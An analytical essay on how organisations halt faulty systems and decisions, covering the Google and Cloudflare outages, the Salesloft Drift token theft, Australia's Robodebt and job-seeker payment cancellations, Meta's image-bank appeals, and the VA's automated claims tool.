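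After recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control until it could repair the system fully. It promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag, distribute data gradually, and make the system *fail open*, which means letting requests through when a check breaks down. Failing open is a fallback chosen in advance that suits usage limits, since the harm is some excess use, but a password or permission check that failed open could let strangers in.

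### Cloudflare: two outages in three weeks

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began in a machine-learning model that scores each request according to whether a bot or a person sent it. Website owners use the scores to decide which visitors to block. The model depends on a file listing its *features*, the characteristics of a request that it uses, and Cloudflare replaced this file every five minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The model normally used about 60 features, but the bad file exceeded the software's limit of 200.

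The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software crashed and showed visitors an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real people. An error budget based on crashes would have caught the first failure but probably not the second.

Finding the cause took more than two hours from the first errors. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, and the network recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. The engineers were not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37 UTC. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had put an earlier, working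 file in place everywhere by 14:30.

As at Google, the restart needed more work. Customers who had been unable to log in all tried again, and the backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the login system for most of an hour. The repairs that Prince announced included more global kill switches for features.

Less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused an outage. On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each request it inspects, to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they decided to turn it off by disabling the rule that ran it.

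Cloudflare (2025) reports that it had used this kill switch several times before and that the engineers followed the written procedure. But nobody had applied it to an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later step in the older software tried to read the rule's results, found none and crashed. The error had been in the code for years. Because the switch took effect across the whole network within seconds, websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed almost at once.

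Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers began reversing it at 09:11 UTC and finished a minute later, 25 minutes after the outage began. The three recoveries went as follows, timed from the first errors:

| Incident | Cause found | Stop or reversal complete | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June | within 10 minutes | 40 minutes | up to about 2 h 40 min in us-central1 |
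| Cloudflare, 18 November | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | "shortly after" the change | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The damage on 5 December also depends on how it is measured. The failure affected 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, which is equivalent to seven minutes of complete failure. Against a 99.9% target, that used 17% of a four-week error budget, just under the level at which Google's example policy would require an investigation. For a customer whose website failed for the full 25 minutes, the outage used 62% of the budget.

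A kill switch was a poor choice for the testing tool. A fast stop is worth its risks when harm is continuing, but the tool was not harming anyone, and an hour's delay would not have hurt customers. The engineers could have turned off the tool gradually, just as they were already introducing the larger inspection size, and the fault would have appeared on a few machines first. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because systems eventually do unexpected things, and operators then need as many ways as possible to change them. That seems right. November's outage might have been much shorter if engineers had been able to disable the bot model alone, provided they had tested how the rest of the software behaved without it.

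Cloudflare froze changes to its network after the second outage and spent the following months on repairs. According to Cloudflare (2026), it now releases most configuration changes in stages with automatic rollback, including control flags like the one involved in December. If the software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one ("fail stale"). If there is no good file, each product either lets the traffic through ("fail open") or refuses it, depending on which does less harm.

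Stopping something in stages is safer but slower. When a rule is blocking real visitors, each minute spent checking the first few machines prolongs the harm, so operators still need a fast route. They can reduce its risk by using it regularly on every type of rule, at a quiet hour and on a small share of traffic. Even careful repairs carry risk. Cloudflare (2026) traces a further outage, on 20 February 2026, to an attempt under the same repair programme to automate the removal of customers' own internet addresses from the network, which staff had done by hand.

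### Salesloft Drift: cutting an integration

Google and Cloudflare could switch off their own software. When the fault is in a connection between companies, several of them may each control part of what is needed to stop it.

Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, a maker of sales software, and many of its users connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift connects using an *OAuth token*, a credential that gives one program access to another without a password, so anyone who steals the token can get the same access.

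Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store their code, and later took tokens from Drift's systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy data from Salesforce customers, mainly to find passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

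Three companies cut connections over the next two and a half weeks. Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, Salesloft's *Trust Center* and the Google researchers' account give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | All existing tokens between Drift and Salesforce |
| 27 August | Salesforce | Drift's connection to Salesforce and two related products |
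| 28 August | Google | Drift's connection to Google Workspace, including e-mail |
| 28 August | Salesforce | All other Salesloft connections to Salesforce |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself |

The first stop came too late to prevent the theft, and it was incomplete. After revoking the tokens, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have put new tokens into the same system before investigators had established how the attacker obtained the old ones. At that point the companies also believed that only the Salesforce connection was affected, but the researchers later found that the attacker had used other Drift tokens on 9 August to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. In such a case, the integration should restart only once investigators know how the attacker obtained the tokens, because the absence of new attacks may only mean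 that the attacker is waiting.

Salesforce's broader stop on 28 August cut off customers who had never used Drift. Salesloft said there was no evidence of malicious activity in its main product, and Mandiant, the security firm it hired, later confirmed that the product's systems were separate from Drift's. The stop looks like a false alarm in hindsight, but it was defensible at the time because nobody outside the investigation could be sure of that separation, and the attacker had been moving from one system to the next.

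During the stop, customers could still send e-mails, make calls and import contacts from a file, but they could not import records from Salesforce or send their activity to it. Their sales forecasts were out of date or inaccessible, and some automated rules stopped running because they depended on updates from Salesforce. Salesloft's other AI agents kept working, partly on data from before the stop. Such an agent can present outdated information about a deal as current, so users need to see the date of its data.

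Salesloft announced on 7 September, a day after publishing Mandiant's findings, that the connection was available again. Both systems had run separately for ten days, and their records no longer matched. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), staff had to help each customer reconcile its data before synchronisation could resume. Drift returned on 16 September without some of its connections. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that Salesforce was keeping its own link to Drift disabled until further notice.

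There were some connections that none of the three companies could disable. Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally, but many customers had linked Drift to other programs with API keys, credentials that the customer creates in the other program. Only the customer could revoke those keys, so Salesloft had to ask each one to do it. Some customers will miss such a request or put it off. Turning off Drift stopped its own software from using the keys, but a thief who had copied a key could still use it elsewhere.

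Salesforce also introduced a case-level hold that month. From 25 August, its AI agents had to ask for human confirmation before cancelling an order, resetting a password or taking certain other actions, but otherwise kept running. This was meant to protect against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a text it reads. The hold protects customers only if people read the requests, and Citigroup's traders show how easily people stop doing so.

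### Authority to contain an incident

Special Publication 800-61 revision 3, the April 2025 guide to responding to computer security incidents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, advises organisations to state in their policies which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. For AI systems, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Neither document sets a level of harm at which someone must act, so each organisation has to set its own trigger.

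Someone authorised to disable a feature must also be able to reach the controls. In both of Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept engineers from tools they needed for the repair, and some internal tools had failed along with the network. The company had "break glass" procedures, which give selected staff extra access in an emergency, but they covered only a handful of people and few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026.

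Such a drill tests only the controls a company owns. For an integration, the company also needs a list of every credential the connection uses, who can revoke each one, and how to reach that person at night. A Drift customer with that list could have revoked its API keys within minutes of the first warning.

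## Welfare payments: Robodebt and Australia's job-seeker penalties

Someone whose welfare payment stops may be unable to pay the rent. Australian officials have twice continued to apply an unlawful rule to people in that position. Under the Robodebt scheme, tribunal members set debts aside one at a time for more than two years while the government kept raising new ones. In a later case about penalties for job seekers, officials suspended the rule, but only ten months after lawyers had questioned it.

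### How averaging created debts

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) began in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. Welfare payments depended on what a person had earned each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported. If the person did not respond, or could not find old payslips, the system treated the average as their actual earnings and raised a debt.

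In an invented example, someone earns A$26,000 in half a year of work, then spends 13 fortnights unemployed and correctly reports no earnings. Averaged over the whole year, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights and issues a A$5,200 debt to someone who owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady incomes, but the incomes of people who move in and out of unemployment are rarely steady.

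### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set one aside because average income did not prove what the person had earned in any particular fortnight. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year, and other members reached the same conclusion. The department accepted each decision for the person concerned but kept averaging everyone else's income.

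The department could keep using averaging after losing at the tribunal because a first-tier decision settles only the case in question. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not normally publish its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. Appeals to the second tier would have produced published reasons, but the department did not appeal against the rulings on averaging, and the people who had won had no reason to. Whatever its motive, the department avoided a public ruling against the whole scheme by accepting each defeat. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that agencies set up a system for identifying them.

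The Department of Social Services received another legal warning in August 2018, when an outside law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging had no proper legal basis. The department left the opinion in draft.

Two Federal Court cases led the government to stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the government recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the need for a ruling. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not support a debt. The government ended the practice on 19 November 2019, and eight days later the court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent.

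That was 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. Even 400 successful appeals would have helped fewer than one in a thousand of them. Suspending the scheme in 2017 would have done little harm by comparison, since many of the supposed debts were already years old and collection could have waited a few more months for legal advice.

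### One changed word

The job-seeker penalties are part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018. People on unemployment payments must apply for jobs, attend appointments and carry out other tasks, together called mutual obligations. Missing one can result in a demerit. After five demerits and two interviews about whether the tasks are suitable, a person enters the "Penalty Zone", where the next failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the one after that costs two. After a third failure, the payment is cancelled, and the person must go four weeks without payment and apply again.

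The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, and Services Australia applies the penalties. (Officials also speak of "suspending" a payment when they withhold it until the person gets back in touch. In the terms used here that is a hold on one person's money. A suspension of the process occurs when the department stops using a whole provision of the Act, which it calls a pause.)

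Until 8 April 2022, the law required cancellation once an official had found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may" and also required the official to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's explanatory material gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how it continued to operate. An official at Services Australia decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment at once. The system had no step for deciding whether to cancel, and officials did not consider the question on their own. The Royal Commission had called Robodebt's removal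 of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, an official took part in every case but decided only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse.

The department told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. The department later said it had never designed the wording "to support automation of decisions". In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on it was "critically important". When the two agencies met four days later, the department repeated that it intended no change in process. The Ombudsman found no further objection from Services Australia.

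The agencies' quality checks did not find the fault either, because most tested whether staff had followed the existing procedure. Staff usually had, but the procedure itself was unlawful. A checker could therefore have reviewed each cancellation individually and passed them all.

### Ten months from the warning to the pause

The department has said that the problem became clear in July 2024. That is when Natalie James, then its Secretary (the most senior official), acted on it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025). The Commonwealth Ombudsman dates the first warning to September 2023, when outside lawyers raised the issue while advising on something else. Both dates can be right, since one marks the first doubt and the other the decision that the doubt was serious enough. The steps in between were slow:

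| Date | What the department did or learned |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers say the cancellations may be unlawful |
| Almost six weeks later | The department formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | It receives the advice in draft |
| 4 July 2024 | James pauses the cancellations |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise the advice |

By the department's count, the system made 985 cancellations between April 2022 and the pause, about 37 a month. They affected 964 people, some of whom had their payments cancelled twice. At the average rate, about 350 cancellations would have come after the first warning, and between 110 and 150 after the draft advice.

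The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He thought that by March 2024 it knew enough to act without delay, and that by carrying on it had passed the risk to job seekers. The low cost of a pause supports his view and arguably justifies an earlier one. Compensation paid so far suggests that a cancellation cost a person roughly A$1,450, so stopping all of them would have cost the government a little over A$50,000 a month. The threat of cancellation may also make people more diligent about their tasks, and a pause would have removed some of that pressure, but the lesser penalties could have continued. For a sum this small, the department hardly needed to be certain that the rule was unlawful.

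The department also did not announce the pause on 4 July, and briefed the Ombudsman's office and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, only on 27 November. Two days later, ACOSS sent a letter, *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality* (2024), asking the minister to contact everyone who might have lost money. An unannounced pause protects people whose cases come later but does not help those who have already lost a payment, because they have no way of knowing that they have a claim.

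### A pause on the wrong provision

After 4 July, the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people who, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, should have kept them. It did so under section 42AM of the Social Security (Administration) Act, whereas James's pause covered section 42AF(2)(d).

Section 42AM applies to people whose payment the government is already withholding. The department notifies them of something they must do, such as contacting their employment services provider, and may cancel the payment if they have not done it within four weeks. The software wrongly counted the four weeks from the date it notified the person of the original failure, which gave people two days fewer than the law allowed. The fault dated from a change in December 2020, and staff noticed it only in September 2024, while making other changes to the system, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation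 decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. The department paused these cancellations on 24 September.

The pause of 4 July had a second gap, and this one is harder to explain. The 2022 amendment had made reductions in payment discretionary as well as cancellations, in the same subsection of the Act. Whatever doubt there was about cancelling a payment automatically seems to apply equally to taking away a week or two of it. Yet the department did not pause the reductions until 6 March 2025, eight months later. In all it made five pauses:

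| Paused on | Decisions covered | Section | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellation for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(d) | Still paused |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellation for not getting back in touch within four weeks | 42AM | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellation and non-payment periods for people who left a job voluntarily or lost it through misconduct | 42AH | Still paused |
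| 6 March 2025 | Reduction for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(c) | Still paused |
| 5 July 2025 | Withholding or cancelling payment for refusing suitable work | 42AG | Withholding resumed on 26 October 2026; cancellation still paused |

*Secretary's statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews* (James, 2025) gives the first four dates, and DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* gives the fifth. James presents the July 2024 and March 2025 pauses as her own decisions and the September pause as the department's, but the department's reply to the Ombudsman lists the September pause as her decision too.

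Some press reports give dates that differ from the official record, which shows that cancellations stopped in July 2024 and shows no pause in January 2025. The wire service AAP wrote that the system had been "paused since 2025" (Garbutt-Young, in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*), and The Guardian wrote that cancellations had stopped in January. The system also did not stop entirely, because the government could still withhold payments from people who missed their tasks. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* places the 2022 amendment in the aftermath of the Robodebt Royal Commission, but the amendment took effect 15 months before the Commission reported.

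Pausing a provision does not guarantee that the software stops applying it, especially when one agency orders the pause and another makes the payments. By October 2025 the department was strengthening its checks with Services Australia to ensure that all the pauses were "being upheld". The department's compensation page for section 42AM covers cancellations up to 31 December 2025, fifteen months after it was supposed to have stopped making them, and gives no reason. The later end date may be a precaution, or it may mean that some cancellations continued. The simplest way to find out would be to publish monthly cancellation counts since the pause.

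### Can an official stop applying the law?

James had no explicit power to pause part of the Act. She relied on her general responsibility for administering it and on her duty as a public servant to act with integrity. She argued that if she had reasonable concerns that decisions were unlawful, she had to change the process or, if she couldn't, pause the decisions.

ACOSS wanted James to go further, and its letter called for the government to stop the whole framework, including the withholding of payments, until an independent review had settled its legality. James refused in February 2025, telling senators, according to InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts*, "I can't not administer the [Social Security] Act." Her objection has some force, because Parliament had passed the framework, and an official who suspends all of a law because parts of its software are faulty comes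 close to repealing it. The change from "must" to "may" made the narrower pause easier to defend, since officials with discretion to cancel can also decide not to.

But by then there was plenty of evidence that the faults went beyond one provision. In 2020 the department's IT staff had found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. The department misjudged the error's effects because job seekers' obligations were on hold during the pandemic. It repaired this error and a related one only in August and September 2023, after they had affected 1,165 people. The repair created a new fault that affected 73 more people, and in May 2024 staff found another, dating from 2018, that had affected 88. The department repaid A$1.23 million to about 1,280 people. InnovationAus reported that ten of the people wrongly penalised had since died, but this does not show that the penalties caused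 their deaths.

One of the department's repairs was to cap everyone's time in the Penalty Zone at 91 days. Previously, further penalties and investigations could extend it. Like a position limit at a trading firm, the cap limits the harm from errors that nobody has found yet.

In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished reviewing the software and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. (Deloitte later corrected some footnotes and references in the report.) By July 2025 the department had stopped every reduction and cancellation under the framework, which was much of what ACOSS had asked for.

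Because the department went one provision at a time, people remained exposed to provisions it hadn't yet examined. People who had left a job voluntarily, for instance, could still lose their payments under section 42AH until 5 March 2025, when, according to DEWR, James paused those decisions too. In July 2024, the department could have paused all cancellations and reductions at once and restarted each provision after it passed a legal check, while still withholding payments from people who missed their tasks. Withholding does less damage, because in 90% of cases the person gets back in touch before the next payment is due and loses nothing.

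### The missing safeguard

The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. ACOSS had negotiated for the framework because it feared what the automated penalties would do.

The department drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it so that it would be consistent with the government-wide rules on automated decisions that were to follow from the Robodebt inquiry. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later.

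It is uncertain whether the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The draft required quality assurance in the design of automated processes, and a serious check of the design against the statute would have exposed the missing decision. But the department said it already had most of these protections, and its existing checks had compared the software with internal rules. If it had applied the framework the same way, it would probably have missed the fault again.

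In September 2026 the department consulted the public on a new draft of the framework. When it restarted part of the penalty system in October, the framework was still not in force, four and a half years after Parliament had required it.

### The partial restart

James had required a clear demonstration that the process complied with the law before any cancellation or reduction resumed. Her successor set a similar condition in August 2026 but left the judgement to himself. Provisions would resume once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software would work lawfully and as intended (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

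This differs from a clinical hold, where the company running a trial must satisfy the FDA before it can continue. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend, and his first recommendation was that cancellations for persistent failures should not resume until the errors were fixed. But he left the Secretary to decide when they had been fixed. The department had taken ten months to act on a warning from its own lawyers, so there was a good case for asking someone outside it to confirm the repairs.

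From 26 October 2026, the government could again cancel payments under section 42AM when people fail to get back in touch within four weeks, and could again withhold payment from people who refuse suitable work. Before then, the department corrected the date from which the system counts the four weeks, rewrote the notices and tested the changes. Staff at the private companies that supervise job seekers must now complete training before they can use the system's compliance functions. They must also declare that a person did refuse work before withholding that person's payment. Requiring a declaration is better than withholding payment by default, but staff could come to click through it routinely, as happened with Citigroup's warnings.

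DEWR says it also deleted all recorded failures and lifted every active payment hold before the restart. This benefited some people who had ignored their obligations, but without it, a payment in November could have depended on records from a system that nobody could vouch for.

The order of the restart makes sense because a wrong start date is a programming error, and testers can check whether the count now begins on the right day. The provisions still paused need a person to exercise judgement where the software used to act alone, and it is much harder to test whether officials are doing that or just approving whatever appears on the screen. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of those decisions. DEWR expects the remaining provisions to resume in early 2027. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, recommends that the department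 monitor trends in the private companies' decisions, which could reveal patterns that reviews of individual files would miss.

### Paying people back

The department itself reviewed the cancellation for each of the 964 people who had lost payments for persistent failures, starting with the records. If the original decision had ignored relevant information in the records, the department repaid the person without asking for anything more. If the records had too little information, or the cancellation looked appropriate, it wrote to the person and invited an explanation, such as illness, family violence or unstable housing.

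By 2 October 2025 more than 600 people had received more than A$870,000, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. The average of about A$1,450 is close to four weeks' payment at the lowest JobSeeker rate the Ombudsman quotes, A$715.10 a fortnight. ACOSS pointed out that people could go without payments for longer, because a new claim took up to four more weeks after the four-week ban. Most of the 964 received money, which suggests that many of the cancellations had more than a technical flaw, because officials had overlooked something already in the files or something the person could have told them.

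The procedure for section 42AM puts more of the burden on the people affected. Since October 2026, the department has been inviting them in batches to claim compensation, and an invitation does not guarantee payment. Some of those who lost payments because they hadn't answered the department's messages will presumably not answer the invitation either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had suggested that the agencies consider large-scale remedies as well as case-by-case ones.

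The department has argued that many of them suffered no loss, because a large majority of those who failed to reconnect said they were employed three months later. But someone who found work in the tenth week would count as employed at three months and might still have spent six weeks with no income. Records of earnings in the weeks after each cancellation would be a better test.

### Who goes without while a dispute lasts

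Section 145 of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* allows the Secretary to keep paying someone who disputes a decision while the review is pending. The power is discretionary, so the person can't count on being paid.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires welfare payments to continue until the recipient has had a hearing. New York City could end payments after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, with a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that recipients must first be able to appear, present evidence and question hostile witnesses, and that an impartial official must decide based on what emerges at the hearing. Justice Brennan wrote that someone who is entitled to welfare and loses it during the dispute may lack "the very means by which to live while he waits".

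The Court accepted that this would cost money. Recipients who lost their hearings could rarely repay what they had received in the meantime, and Brennan answered that the government could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly. In dissent, Justice Black predicted that officials who could not easily remove people from the rolls would take longer to admit them. His worry is reasonable, because a delay at the start of a claim can hurt an eligible applicant as much as a cut-off does.

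Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend that right to people receiving disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest in the payment, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. These are close to the quantities in the first section's break-even condition. The Court thought that losing disability benefits caused less hardship than losing welfare, because they were not based on financial need, and that errors were less likely, because the decisions usually relied on medical reports.

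Continued payment is still a case-level hold, with the usual limits. Under the rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, coverage generally continues only if the person asks for a hearing before the date of the cut, so a person who misses the notice loses this protection. The agency may also end coverage before the hearing decision if the hearing shows that the only issue is one of law or policy. A recipient who accepts the facts but argues that the rule is unlawful, as people caught by Robodebt's averaging could have done, may therefore have the weakest claim to be paid in the meantime.

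In 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, chose the opposite fallback and stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families while it made inquiries. HMRC claimed to have been right in most cases, but that could be true even if it made more than 11,000 mistakes. The government had expected the programme to save £350 million over five years, based on a pilot in which a small team ended 2,600 claims.

Before it stopped any payments, HMRC could have calculated that asking families first and waiting a month for a reply, as it agreed to do that November, would cost little. Child benefit for one child was £26.05 a week, or about £113 a month. If all 23,500 families had one child and had emigrated, an extra month's payment would have cost £2.7 million, less than 1% of the expected savings. With two children each, it would have cost £4.4 million.

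## When reversed decisions should stop the rule: Meta's image banks and US veterans' claims

Nothing obliged the Australian government to re-examine Robodebt's averaging rule, however many debts were overturned. An organisation can decide in advance what reversal rate will trigger a suspension or at least a review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an alert of this kind in 2022, but nobody acted on it in time. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) does not appear to have published such a threshold for a tool it plans to use on 90% of claims.

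### How an image bank repeats a mistake

Meta's image banks, which it calls Media Matching Service banks, let software recognise pictures that reviewers have already judged. When reviewers decide that a picture breaks a rule, Meta converts it into a *hash*, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and stores the hash in a bank for that rule. Software then looks for matching pictures. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that Meta can set a bank to delete a match, cover it with a warning or leave it alone because reviewers have found the picture harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts. (Meta created the Oversight Board to review its content decisions. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.)

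A bank saves reviewers from judging the same picture thousands of times, but it also repeats any mistake they make. Two reviewers must agree before a picture goes into a bank that enforces the policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. If each wrongly flagged one in 20 harmless pictures, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag one in 400. The protection is probably weaker than that, because a picture that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the other.

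### 210 successful appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of three officers beating someone on the ground, drawn to resemble the national police crest. Meta removed the post 16 months later because the cartoon matched a picture it had mistakenly added to its bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The software also removed other people's copies. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%), but the cartoon stayed in the bank.

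Each successful appeal restored one post, but the rule would keep removing the cartoon until Meta took it out of the bank. Meta had an automatic alert for banked pictures with many successful appeals, and this alert reached an engineering team at about the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for reviewing it. Unlike the e-mails that Knight Capital's staff ignored, Meta's message was designed as an alert, but Meta apparently had not required a particular person to act on it by a particular time.

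The user whose case reached the Board had lost the appeal because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. That user was apparently one of only five who lost. The 210 users who won had their posts back and little reason to complain further, so the faulty entry was discovered through a user who had lost. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

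Meta told the Board how many posts the software had removed but did not let the Board publish the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of users appealed. The age of the user's post suggests that the software was searching old posts, in which case it may have removed many copies at once. Pausing the entry after the first few reversals would then have been too late for most of those posts. A stop rule for an image bank should therefore also require the company to restore everything the entry has already removed.

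### Meta's reply and its circuit breaker

The Board asked Meta to reassess any banked picture with high rates of both appeal and successful appeal. It also asked Meta to remove wrong entries within a time limit and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta was to tell the Board what rates would trigger a review and to confirm publicly that the reviews were active for all banks of violating content.

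Meta partly agreed to the reassessments in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It said that different teams ran the banks and that no single team could impose a uniform solution. For some established banks, staff already pulled pictures with a high appeal rate within 48 hours for possible review. Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matching pictures after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. The circuit breaker goes further than the Board's recommendation, because a picture under review can keep causing removals unless somebody pauses it.

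Meta refused to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they could mislead because a later step in the process may correct an earlier error. That is true of some errors, but in the cartoon case the appeals corrected decisions on individual posts and left the entry in the bank. CDT (2022), an American digital-rights group, had commented on the case that Meta published little about the bank, and that it was unclear whether the bank included hashes from a database Meta shared with other companies. A wrong entry in a shared database could be harder to correct, since each company might have to stop using it.

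In its *Q3 2023 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2023), Meta declared the reassessment recommendation complete after setting up a working group to standardise how its teams manage the banks. Meta promised reassessment "where applicable", but the Board had wanted confirmation for every bank. Meta moved the time limit to its list of long-term work. In its *H2 2023 Transparency Report*, the Oversight Board credited Meta with refining the banks but gave no figures.

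A year later, Meta still classed a separate recommendation as long-term work. This recommendation was to publish the number of automated removals and the share that human reviewers reverse, but Meta planned to give the Board a confidential overview of accuracy instead. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described the first version of a new measure of how often its enforcement is correct. It also described a company-wide shift from automated detection towards user reports. The shift should reduce automated mistakes by reducing automated removals, but it is unclear how far it affects the image banks. Meta does not appear to have published the reversal rate at which it pauses or reviews an entry.

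Such a pause should cover only the single picture. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a 2024 case in which Meta put an explicit AI-generated image into a bank so that its software would find and remove copies. Switching off a whole bank because of one cartoon could let images like that one back onto the site. The case also shows that appeal figures can miss wrong decisions, because an appeal that nobody reads can't produce a reversal. A user had reported the image and then appealed, and Meta's system closed both the report and the appeal without anyone looking at them.

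### Veterans' claims: more errors, but from what?

The VA pays compensation to veterans with injuries or illnesses connected to their service, and by law it must help them gather evidence for their claims. In December 2021 it introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support. The tool collects a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. It also classifies the claim as ready for a decision or needing another medical examination. A human rater then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference.

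The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, investigated what followed, and KSL published the investigation. The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%. The VA's press secretary said there was "no evidence" that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the increase to veterans taking four times as many denials to this kind of review as in 2020.

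Higher volume probably explains most of the rise in the count. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, which leaves about 65,000 errors unexplained, though the comparison is rough because the department's figure starts a year earlier. But more reviews do not by themselves explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of decisions, and the press secretary did not address that figure when The Beam presented it to him.

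That doesn't show that the tool is responsible, because the published figures don't separate its errors from those of staff. The kinds of claims may have changed, reviewers may have become stricter, or veterans may have got better at choosing which denials to challenge. Employees have complained that the tool misses important details in documents. In 2025 the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's records in an asthma claim. Such cases show that the tool makes mistakes, but staff working without it make them too.

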